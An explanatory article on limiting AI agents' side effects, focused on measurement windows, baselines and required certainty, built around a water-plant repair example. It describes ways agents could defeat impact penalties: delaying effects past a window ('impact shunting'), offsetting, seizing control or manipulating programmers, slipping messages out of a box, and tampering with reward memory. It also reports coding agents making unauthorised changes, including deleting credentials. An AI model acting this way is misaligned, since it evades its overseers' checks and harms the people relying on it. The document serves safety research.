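# Limiting an AI agent's side effects over time: measurement windows and required certainty

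## What it means to limit an agent's side effects, and where time comes in

In AI safety, a *side effect* is a change that an AI agent causes and that its task did not call for. An agent is any system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as a robot or a language model with access to someone's calendar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the box, so it will probably knock the vase over. An *impact limit* is a penalty or constraint on how much the agent may change the world beyond its task. It should protect the vase even though nobody told the robot to avoid breaking it.

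Much of the theory is older than the agents it now applies to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, each with an explicit set of changes that the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of both figures comes from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, the share among successful runs falls to 4.1%, which is probably the better estimate of how often a model with a clear task makes unauthorised changes.

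Developers already ask for restraint in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as one way to make an assistant's errors less harmful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". These phrases don't specify what counts as a side effect or how long after an action effects still count.

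### Why not simply list what is forbidden

A designer who worries about the vase can subtract reward for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a room also has sockets the robot could short out and walls it could damage, and that penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) add that the list of things to prohibit grows with the agent's power. A weak agent with the goal of curing someone's cancer will look for compounds that attack the tumour. A very powerful one must also be prohibited from killing the patient, since that would destroy the cancer cells too, and then from imprisoning people or making them unhappy, with no obvious end to the list.

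*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the agent's reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is relatively easy to write, because the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part is harder, because it has to cover everything else, including all the things that should stay as they are. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the environment part. This substitute is plausible because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change will more often make things worse than better.

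Some evidence suggests that lists work when somebody writes them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests with and without a block of text stating what the user consented to. On paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. But users rarely write such a block, and Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent given one just matches its actions against the text and stops working out the boundaries for itself. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder did so, but also deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials.

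A general limit on side effects still depends partly on human preferences. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on several impact measures, conceded on the AXRP podcast that a useful measure probably cannot be neutral about values. Spilling a bucket of ordinary water into a swimming pool doesn't matter, for example, but spilling a bucket of some special liquid may matter a great deal. She argued that a rough heuristic such as "change little" may still be easier to capture than everything people want, and might be enough to rule out catastrophes. She also said that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same environment afterwards. If nobody ever used the room again, the broken vase would not matter. On that account, the harm from a side effect comes later, sometimes well after the agent has finished.

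### Penalty and constraint

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's overall utility as

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. They want $u$ to have an upper bound, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has $R = 0$. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, while any action with $R > 1/\mu$ scores below 0. So the agent never chooses an action whose impact exceeds $1/\mu$. Without the bound on $u$, a large enough task reward could pay for any amount of impact.

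Whether the agent is both useful and safe then depends on $\mu$, and nobody knows the right value. A designer could start with a very high $\mu$, so that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the designer might lower $\mu$ a million times without effect and, on the next step, jump past the useful range into dangerous behaviour.

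A made-up example with three options shows how such a jump can happen. Doing nothing has $u = 0$ and $R = 0$, a careful plan has $u = 0.4$ and $R = 0.5$, and a drastic plan has $u = 1$ and $R = 1$. Doing nothing scores highest for any $\mu$ above 1, and the drastic plan scores highest for any $\mu$ below 1. The agent doesn't pick the careful plan at any value of $\mu$.

A constraint handles this case better. The agent maximises $u$ subject to $R \le c$, where $c$ is a fixed threshold, and with $c = 0.6$ it picks the careful plan. Amodei and colleagues suggest something similar, giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. But a constraint is rigid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. A constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable forbids breaking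 eggs, however much anyone wants the omelette. With a suitably weighted penalty, the agent would break eggs for the large reward of an omelette but would not walk through a vase to save a few seconds. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the penalty unless the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

Mathematically the two forms are close relatives. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets out an objective in which an agent maximises success while the probability of overspending a budget stays under a cap. A multiplier then turns the cap into a penalty and acts as the price of overspending. The budgets in question cover the agent's own costs and have nothing to do with side effects, but the form carries over:

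$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(R \le c) \ge q.$$

The number $q$ is how sure the agent must be of staying within the limit. The formula $U = u - \mu R$ has no separate parameter for this, and $R$ averages over uncertainty about the impact.

### What goes into the measure

Naiff and Goel (2023) say in *Low-impact agency* that quantifying $R$ requires a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference from that world, and a model that predicts the effects of the agent's actions.

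The default world, or *baseline*, is the course of events with which one compares the agent's actions. Amodei and colleagues note that if the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, an agent penalised for any distance from it will resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. The usual baseline is therefore what would happen if the agent did nothing, and authors differ mainly over when this imagined inaction begins. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent was never successfully switched on. To make that world possible, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash.

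The measure of difference has to pick out changes that matter. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals describes the world by a vast number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing $V$ for one possible combination of their values, $X$ for the event that the agent is on and $\neg X$ for the event that it is off, they define

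$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

So $R$ is the largest difference that the agent's presence makes to the probability of any such combination. Choosing the quantities carelessly can make the measure absurd. Naiff and Goel relay the example of an agent that shifts the Earth's balance very slightly, which displaces the orbits of planets a billion years later. Measured by displaced mass, that effect is far larger than killing every human being.

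$R$ compares probabilities that the agent itself estimates, which is partly deliberate. If the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a very close election, Armstrong and Levinstein do not want the result to count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast. But as the agent's predictions improve, fewer effects are exempt for this reason. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent able to foresee the detailed consequences of everything it does has a stronger incentive to do nothing. Making the agent worse at prediction would not solve this, because it must foresee side effects to avoid them.

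### A repair at a water plant

To see how time matters, suppose a pump at a water plant has failed and the operators ask a repair agent to get it running again. If the agent does nothing, which is the baseline, the plant's staff will repair the pump by their usual, slower method. The agent's method restores the flow sooner but slightly weakens the seal on a storage tank, raising the chance that the tank becomes contaminated from 0.001 each day under the baseline to 0.002.

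These numbers are hazard rates. A *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next time step, given that it has not happened yet. If $D$ is the day on which contamination first occurs, the hazard rate on day $t$ is

$$h_t = P(D = t \mid D \ge t),$$

which equals 0.001 for every $t$ under the baseline and 0.002 for every $t$ after the faster repair. The condition matters. Seen from today, the chance that the tank first becomes contaminated on day 400 is less than 0.002, because contamination may well come earlier. And since the rates stay constant, a tank that has stayed clean for a year is no safer the next morning than it was on the first day.

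The side effect is the extra 0.001 probability per day. Nobody can see it by looking at the tank, which would be clean on most days after either repair. It exists only as a gap between two probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein express this gap as a difference, but it can also be expressed as a quotient, the *impact ratio*.

### Four choices about time

A designer who wants to limit this side effect must decide how long the agent acts, how far ahead its goal reaches, when impact is measured, and how sure the agent must be about each moment. These four choices are easy to confuse, but making one does not settle the others.

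The repair agent might act for a single afternoon. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, each run ended after at most sixteen steps. A short working time limits what an agent can do but not how long the results last, so the weak seal stays in place after the repair agent is switched off.

How far ahead the goal extends is a separate matter. The operators might reward the agent for a pump that runs tonight, or for all the water that the plant delivers over the next month. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, designers often set this time span with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and daily steps, rewards more than a few hundred days away hardly count. A goal that ends tonight is a safeguard in one respect, since the agent gains nothing by gathering resources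 for next year, but it also gives the agent no reason to avoid a weak seal.

To count contamination against an agent, a penalty has to cover the days on which the contamination can occur. The period in which differences from the baseline count is the *measurement window*. In one version of their measure, Armstrong and Levinstein look at a slice of the future perhaps fifty years after the agent starts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a fixed finite horizon. It defines an action as side-effect-bearing if, one step later, designated parts of the outside world, such as ledgers and production systems, differ from what they would be after a null action. It exempts changes that the agent alone can freely and instantly reverse within agreed limits of time and cost.

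The window matters most for a *delayed effect*, a change that appears only some time after the action that causes it. A water sample taken on the evening of the repair would almost certainly be clean, whoever had fixed the pump. Krakovna and colleagues count later differences, but their formulas apply the same discount factor to future task rewards and future side effects. This is convenient, but a designer may want to weight the two separately. The plant's operators, for example, could reasonably care about this month's water deliveries and about contamination ten years from now.

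*Available certainty* is the probability, on the agent's evidence, that the limit will be respected at a given future time, and *required certainty* is the lowest available certainty at which an action is still allowed. The effect of the hazard rate depends on how the limit is worded. If the limit is that the tank must be free of contamination, the hazard rate lowers the available certainty with each passing day, even for an agent that knows the rate exactly. If the limit is that the daily hazard rate must not exceed 0.002, the available certainty depends on how well the agent knows the condition of the seal. It may be very high for tomorrow, just after an inspection, and much lower for a day ten years off, by which time other people will have worked on the tank. Under either wording, available certainty is defined for a particular date, so a designer who requires the same certainty for every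 date imposes a different limit from one who lets the requirement vary with the date.

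## Choosing when measurement starts and stops

In 2013, before his paper with Levinstein, Stuart Armstrong proposed a deliberately odd test case for impact limits. An agent in a box has to make one paperclip. One hour after the start, an explosion destroys the box and everything in it, including the agent and the paperclip. The penalty counts only differences from the baseline inside F, a region of spacetime that begins two hours after the start.

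This is useless for getting paperclips, but the timing solves a problem. If one compares complete descriptions of the future with and without the agent, hardly any description has a noticeable probability in both cases, because one set of futures has an agent running in a box and the other doesn't. The measured difference is then close to its maximum even if the agent makes its paperclip and sits still. After the explosion, both sets of futures contain a cloud of hot debris. If the agent only made a paperclip, an observer confined to F would struggle to work out whether it had ever been on. But if it got something out of the box in the first hour, such as a copy of itself or a message to a sympathetic engineer, that would probably leave traces in F.

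The explosion has to happen in the baseline too, because otherwise it would count as the agent's largest side effect. The second hour presumably gives the debris time to mix until the paperclip's former position makes no detectable difference.

"Two hours after the start" is slightly ambiguous, because observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. They would draw the boundary of F in different places. Armstrong's design therefore also has a Lorentz-invariant version of F, meaning one on which all such observers agree. The natural way to write such a region uses the spacetime interval in place of a clock reading. With $t$ for the time since the start, $r$ for the distance from the box and $c$ for the speed of light, it is

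$$F = \{(t, r) : t > 0,\; t^2 - r^2/c^2 \ge (2\text{ hours})^2\}.$$

At the box, this region begins after exactly two hours. On the far side of the Earth it begins less than a microsecond later, so the correction hardly matters for tasks on this planet, but it does matter for signals that leave. A flash of light emitted into empty space after one hour enters the region at $t = 2.5$ hours. A flash emitted after one minute takes five days to enter it, and one emitted at the first instant never does, though anything it hits will enter eventually.

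### Leaving room for the task

Armstrong's explosion makes the two sets of futures converge before measurement starts. Most useful tasks don't allow this, because people want the results to last. If an agent produces a cure for cancer, the people cured will notice they are well, hospitals will lose income and the population will grow. If the limit counts these consequences, the agent has a reason to prevent them, in the extreme case by causing enough other deaths to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. Exempting everything that follows from the task doesn't work either, because the exemption would also cover the enormous damage that a recklessly designed cure could do later.

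Starting measurement late helps when the future with the agent's action and the baseline future converge by themselves, as they partly do at the water plant. Until the staff would have finished using their slower method, the restored flow differs from the baseline, so a limit that applied to it immediately would penalise the agent for doing what the operators asked. From the date the staff would have finished, the pump runs in both cases and the only remaining difference is the weaker seal, so that date is a sensible time to start measuring the flow.

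A late start is bad for measuring contamination, which can happen on the first night. It can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. Suppose the limit counts only first contaminations that occur after the end of year one and before the end of year ten. The chance of contamination during the uncounted first year is 0.52 after the faster repair and 0.31 under the baseline. Because the faster repair makes early contamination more likely, it lowers the probability of a counted event from about 0.67 to 0.48, and the agent appears to have made the tank safer.

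The designer can avoid this by asking whether contamination has happened by a given date, including before the window opened. The designer can also start measuring different quantities at different times. But then someone has to decide which changes belong to the task, and a general impact limit was supposed to spare the designer much of that work.

### How a longer window can allow more

Whether a longer window makes a limit stricter depends on how the limit uses the window. In the simplest version, a longer window does not always make the limit stricter.

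If the hazard rate is $h$ every day, the tank stays clean through day $T$ with probability $(1-h)^T$, because it has to get through $T$ days in a row. The chance of contamination by day $T$ is therefore $1-(1-h)^T$. Subtracting the baseline from the faster repair gives

$$\Delta(T) = \left(1 - 0.998^T\right) - \left(1 - 0.999^T\right) = 0.999^T - 0.998^T.$$

| End of window | Chance of contamination, baseline | Chance of contamination, faster repair | Difference |
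| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 0.0296 | 0.0583 | 0.029 |
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 693 days | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 0.974 | 0.9993 | 0.025 |

Now suppose the limit is that the agent may not raise the chance of contamination, measured at the end of the window, by more than 0.05. The agent may carry out the repair if the window is 30 days or ten years, but not if it is one year. The limit forbids the repair for windows from 55 days to a little over eight years long.

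The shape of the curve has a simple explanation. Write $s$ for the probability that the tank is still clean under the baseline, so $s = 0.999^T$. Since $0.998$ is almost exactly $0.999^2$, the corresponding probability after the faster repair is about $s^2$, and

$$\Delta(T) \approx s - s^2 = s(1-s).$$

This is small when $s$ is near 1, because little has had time to go wrong, and when $s$ is near 0, because nearly every tank is contaminated by then, regardless of who repaired the pump. It peaks at $s = 1/2$, near day 693, when the tank has even odds of still being clean under the baseline.

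The ten-year window allows the repair because contamination is almost as likely in the baseline by the end of ten years, even though the seal is still as weak. The operators would probably not accept this reason, since they care whether contamination comes in the second year or the fifth, and the faster repair cuts the average time to contamination from 1,000 days to 500.

One fix is to apply the limit to every date in the window and not just to the last one:

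$$\max_{t \le T} \Delta(t) \le 0.05.$$

The left side can never fall as $T$ grows, so a longer window is at least as strict, and the repair fails for any window of 55 days or more. Another fix is to add up $\Delta(t)$ over all the days in the window, which gives the expected number of clean days lost by choosing the faster repair. The sum is about half a day over the first 30 days, 47 days over the first year and 474 days over ten years, and it approaches 500 if the window never ends. It also never falls as the window lengthens, but the designer needs a limit in days to replace 0.05.

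The same problem affects Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of looking at a slice of the future fifty years after the start. By then, the chance that the tank has ever been contaminated differs by about one in 85 million. The slice would have to include something else that differs, such as records of when the contamination happened or the health of people who drank the water.

### Pushing effects past the end

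A short window has a more obvious weakness because it misses any effects that occur after it ends. The weak seal's effects fall outside a 30-day window by accident, but an agent that plans around the window could also delay effects past its end on purpose.

Suppose an even faster repair leaves the tank with a hazard rate of 0.004 per day. This raises the chance of contamination by day 30 by about 0.084, so a limit of 0.05 rules it out. But the agent could add a temporary clamp that holds the hazard rate at its baseline of 0.001 for the first 20 days and then falls off. The increase at day 30 is then 0.029, the same as for the ordinary faster repair and within the limit. From day 21 on, the tank is four times as likely to become contaminated each day as it would have been without the agent. A clamp that held for 31 days would reduce the measured increase to zero.

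Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, calls this "impact shunting" and lists it among several strategies that could defeat his proposal. The proposal penalises an agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The agent works in epochs, which should be much longer than its plans. Turner suggests a hundred years as an example. Each action adds to a running total of impact, in units based on the impact of making one paperclip, and the total resets to zero when a new epoch begins. An agent would shunt impact by using some mechanism to delay an effect until the epoch is over, or until after the further period over which the measure assesses the agent's abilities.

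Turner calculates the penalty both right after the action and after the agent's plan ends, then uses the larger result. The first calculation picks up effects that would fade by the end of the plan, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, and the second picks up effects that build slowly. Krakovna and colleagues account for slow effects by simulating what happens if the agent acts once and then does nothing. Neither method detects an effect that starts after the last date the measure covers.

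Even without a clamp, the agent may have a reason to delay high-impact work until near the end of the epoch, because the penalty covers less and less of the long term as the end approaches. Turner considers making the epoch infinitely long but rejects the idea because the long-term impact of the reference paperclip would probably shrink to zero, in which case his rules would make the agent do nothing. He also considers a window that always extends the same length of time into the future. This seems to make the agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would plan actions it expects to reject later, once the window has moved.

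Turner's main suggestion is to give a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects of achieving its goal within the epoch, compared with doing nothing. Since the goal is worth at most 1, the penalty always exceeds what the agent could gain. This check would catch the clamp if fitting it were a separate action, because the clamp doesn't help repair the pump. If "repair the pump" is a single action that includes fitting a clamp, it passes the check, so Turner proposes comparing such actions with what an agent that cared only about the task would do. He also suggests that people could commit in advance to shutting down any agent that idles for a long time and then resumes work. He thinks these measures would probably be enough but has no proof.

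One of Turner's grid worlds offers slight evidence that agents respond to where a plan ends. The agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. It put off crossing the dog's path until near the end of its plan, because entering the path earlier and then stopping would have carried a penalty. This isn't shunting, and the agent did no harm, but the timing of its behaviour came from how the penalty handled time rather than from anything about the dog.

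### When every action touches everything

Using a much longer window to counter shunting also gives an action time to affect more things. Light and changes in gravitational pull take about eight minutes to travel from the Earth to the Sun. After that, even the choice of a plant in someone's garden has shifted the Sun's atoms by a tiny amount. If the measure counts how many things end up different at all, every action reaches the maximum almost immediately.

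Suppose $R$ takes its maximum value for every action except doing nothing. If the limit is a penalty, as in $U = u - \mu R$, the term $\mu R$ is the same for all of these actions and can't affect the choice between them. The agent then either does nothing or does whatever scores best on the task, with no restraint. If the limit is a constraint $R \le c$, it rules out all of these actions, however harmless.

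Testing might not reveal this problem. An agent with a crude model of the world may predict that most of its actions affect only a few things, and the penalty will then work as intended. If the agent later learns enough physics, it will predict that all of its actions affect everything. The penalty would then stop working as the agent became more capable, and possibly after people had lost the ability to switch the agent off.

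Measuring the size of each change, instead of just counting changes, doesn't fully solve the problem. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into large ones, and starting a pump today probably leads to different storms next year. If the measure adds up how far every air molecule has moved from where it would have been, starting the pump already produces most of the possible total, and deliberately steering a hurricane into a city would add very little.

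A capable agent could also try to suppress the chaos. If the penalty punishes any departure from the course the world would have taken, the agent can lower it by forcing the world back onto that course. It might build a system to control the weather, or manipulate its programmers into behaving as they would have without it. In the extreme case, it would fill the planet with machinery to hold everything in place. Giving more weight to the important variables doesn't help much, because the agent would then concentrate on controlling those. This is the most serious objection to long windows, because a limit meant to keep the agent's influence small gives it a reason to acquire as much power as it can. The incentive grows with the length of the window, since matching the baseline for a century takes far more control than matching it for a day.

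### Subtracting in the right order

The part of this objection about chaos has a fairly good answer, which depends on the agent estimating probabilities before it compares them. In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the agent estimates the probability of an outcome if it is on and the probability if it is off, then subtracts one from the other. The alternative is to estimate directly how different the two futures are likely to be.

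Suppose one hurricane will hit one of 100 coastal towns next year. Starting the pump disturbs the atmosphere enough to reshuffle which town it hits, but nobody can predict how. Each town's probability of being hit is 0.01 whether the agent is on or off, so the first method, which compares these probabilities, gives a difference of zero for every town and ignores the unforeseeable effect. Someone who compares the futures directly would find a 99% chance that the agent changes which town the hurricane hits, and would record an enormous impact.

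The first method also removes most of the agent's incentive to control the weather. Unpredictable storms no longer add to the agent's penalty, while forcing the weather onto a fixed path would turn a spread of possible outcomes into a near certainty. This would create a large and entirely predictable difference between the two distributions, so the agent would receive a large penalty.

However, the method can leave out foreseeable harms if the designer picks the wrong quantities. Suppose an agent releases a poison that will kill one person in a city of a million, and it can't tell which person. Each inhabitant's probability of death rises by only one in a million, so a measure that looks at inhabitants one by one registers almost no change. The measure has to include the total number of poisonings in the city, which almost certainly rises from zero to one. Otherwise, it will leave out a nearly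 certain death because the victim is unknown. Similarly, nobody can predict the day on which the water plant's tank becomes contaminated, but the doubling of the hazard rate is foreseeable.

The reply deals with butterfly effects, but the original objection about power still applies wherever the agent can predict its effects. With a one-year window, the faster repair raises the chance of contamination by 0.21, above the limit of 0.05. The agent could get under the limit by strengthening the seal, or by taking over the tank's maintenance for a year and locking the staff out. A limit on contamination alone doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent that can predict more of its effects has more of them to control.

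### Effects that fade and effects that last

How far ahead the window should reach depends partly on whether the differences an action causes persist or fade. Chaos helps because, in many chaotic systems whose possible states stay within bounds, any initial probability distribution settles towards the same long-run distribution. Today's weather affects tomorrow's forecast but has practically no effect on the chance of rain on a given date ten years from now. If an action shifts the probability of rain by 0.2 and half of the remaining shift disappears each day, the shift is below 0.001 after eight days. A measure that subtracts probabilities will show almost no effect after that, even though the actual weather may be completely different from what it would have been.

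This argument depends on the bounds. Wealth and technology have physical limits, but humanity is so far from them that economic growth has continued for a long time without settling into a steady distribution. An agent that gains resources can use them to gain more, and the difference from the baseline then grows. A sum growing at 5% a year is more than eleven times as large after fifty years.

People disagree about how much an agent could gain by planning far ahead. One view is that the long-run future has a predictable part, which simple rules already forecast about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part that amounts to noise, so even a very capable agent would gain little. The other is that slow and fast processes run alongside each other, so an agent could plan for the slow ones first and work back to what it should do this week. The second view seems more plausible for resources,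 since people and companies already plan this way with some success. An impact limit only requires that some effects last, and gains in resources clearly can, so we don't have to settle the whole question.

The contaminated tank fits neither description, because the difference in probability rises to 0.25 and then shrinks towards zero, as it does for the weather, but the harm hasn't been undone. A difference near zero at the end of a window can mean that the world has recovered or that the same harm would have happened later anyway, and the designer can't tell which from the number alone.

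A long window adds little for effects that fade, and a measurement taken only at its end will miss them altogether. A long window may also be unnecessary for gains in resources, because a measure can count resources as soon as the agent holds them, without predicting what the agent will do with them in thirty years. Turner's penalty attempts this, since money, computing power and access all immediately raise an agent's ability to pursue other goals. Early measurement works less well for the seal, unless someone thought to include the condition of seals in the measure.

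### Limiting the goal instead

All of these designs put no limit on how far the agent's goal extends, and try to measure its effects on the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) instead limits the goal and doesn't measure impact. Its agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and chooses actions only to maximise the reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

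The safety argument is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over and all its rewards are fixed. So gaining power outside can't raise any reward that BoMAI is trying to get, even if BoMAI knows exactly how to do it. Armstrong's design also puts the agent in a box for a short time, but it needs the explosion and the region F to detect whether something got out. BoMAI needs neither, because it has no reason to get anything out.

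Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it might infer that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. If BoMAI settled on the stored number, it could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory. Cohen and colleagues propose making BoMAI favour world models that use little memory to predict events within an episode. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen until the door opens, so BoMAI should end up with the second kind.

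They prove that, with a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will probably settle on such harmless models eventually. It also learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor who guides its exploration. The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory than the true model, which is plausible but not established. Their evidence is that memory use grew with the size of the environment among better-performing agents on a public leaderboard. The proof does not establish how BoMAI behaves before it has learned enough, and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run. The result is best read as showing that a capable agent without outside ambitions is possible in theory.

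A limited goal also doesn't prevent accidents, such as those caused by a repair agent whose goal ends tonight. If an operator asked BoMAI how to repair the pump, it would try to give an answer that the operator rewards before leaving the room. The answer would have to be convincing, but correct only as far as the operator could tell. A weak seal that nobody notices for a month wouldn't affect the reward. It is also unclear how to give an agent a limited goal. Training an agent on short tasks doesn't guarantee that it cares only about short tasks, because an agent with long-term aims could also perform well on them and then behave differently after training.

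Combining a goal that ends tonight with a ten-year measurement window removes some of the protection that the short goal gave, because the impact penalty is part of what the agent optimises. If the agent loses score for contamination in year eight, it has a reason to influence what happens that year. This may still be a good trade for a repair agent with little power, but for a very capable agent it brings back the incentive to keep the world from changing.

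A short goal can also make an agent reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that have a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it, but the agent can never lose more than it has. One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. Its reward is 10 if the user is satisfied, 1 if neutral, −20 if dissatisfied and −100 if very dissatisfied. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can also give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, or an extreme answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied. The expected reward is 1 for asking, 7 for the moderate answer and 4.5 for the extreme answer, so the moderate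 answer is best.

Now suppose one round is left and the budget is 10. The assistant can't lose more than 10, so it loses the same amount from either kind of dissatisfaction. The expected rewards become 1 for asking, 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so the assistant picks the extreme answer. The user still bears the full −100 if that answer goes wrong.

When many rounds remain, an assistant that runs out of budget also loses everything it could have earned later, so a 5% risk of running out matters far more two hundred rounds before the end than in the last round, where it matters little. When Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared optimal policies for different horizons, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. They also found that a larger penalty for the bad outcome doesn't help when the budget is low, because the agent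 already ignores losses beyond what it has. The agent needs a better reward for the safe action instead.

The model has a single resource, and the agent knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, so the exact numbers won't carry over to real systems. The result also doesn't apply directly to BoMAI, whose rewards are never negative. "Safe" here means only that the agent is likely to keep operating, not that it has few side effects. If the operators reward the repair agent for a month of water deliveries and not just for tonight's flow, it has more to lose from a gamble that could wreck the pump. It will take better care of the seal only if contamination would interrupt deliveries within that month, and the chance of any contamination in the first 30 days is under 6%.

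## How measures count effects that arrive late

If the repair agent weakens the seal today and the tank becomes contaminated next month, a designer can penalize the agent on either date. A penalty next month requires comparing the tank with a baseline, so someone has to decide what the baseline looks like a month after the repair. A penalty today requires the agent to have a model that predicts the contamination.

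Researchers in reinforcement learning worked out most of the options between 2018 and 2021, and tested them in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of squares. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the reward for the task. The baseline state is $s'$, the function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ does the job that $\mu$ did in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

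### Where the baseline branches off

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step.

| Baseline | Symbol | The water plant on day 30 |
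| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The pump is broken, as it was when the agent arrived |
| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$ | The staff have had 30 days to work on the pump, and the seal has its full strength |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The agent has repaired the pump and weakened the seal, and skips only its latest action |

The starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to resist changes it didn't cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In their example, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent may take the dish off the belt because nobody can restore it once eaten. An inaction baseline removes this reason, because the customer eats the dish in that baseline too.

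The inaction baseline has a different fault, called *offsetting*, in which the agent collects a reward and then undoes its work to avoid penalties. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so every step on which the rescued vase stays whole counts as a deviation. The agent can stop the penalties by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if the operators gave the repair agent a single reward for restarting the pump, it could restart the pump, take the reward, and switch the pump off again until the date when the staff would have finished.

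*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the rescue, so putting the vase back would count as a deviation. The agent is penalized for each change only once, when it acts, and not for leaving the result alone.

### Simulating both branches

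If a measure updates its baseline as the agent acts, the baseline soon includes the delayed effects of the agent's earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but intact, so little has changed. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall. The vase would break whatever the agent did next, so the measure doesn't count the breakage as the agent's effect.

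On the day of the tank repair, a stepwise comparison measures a 0.001 increase in the chance of contamination. From the next day on, both branches include the weak seal, so the comparison measures no difference. The total penalty is therefore 0.001, although the repair raises the chance of contamination within a year by 0.21.

The usual remedy is the *inaction rollout*. Before penalizing an action, the agent simulates one future in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start of that step. At the plant, the first simulation has a weak seal throughout, and the second has a slower repair by the staff and a strong seal. On the day of the repair, the agent receives a penalty for the difference between the two simulations on later days.

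It can compare them at one later date or at all of them. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated both futures up to the ninth time step and compared them there, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 formula averages over every later step:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right).$$

Here $V_x$ is the value of a state for some purpose $x$, such as keeping the tank clean, and $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the simulated state after $k$ steps of inaction. The penalty depends on the gap in $RV_x$ between the actual state and the baseline state. The sum has no final step, but $\gamma^k$ gives later steps less weight.

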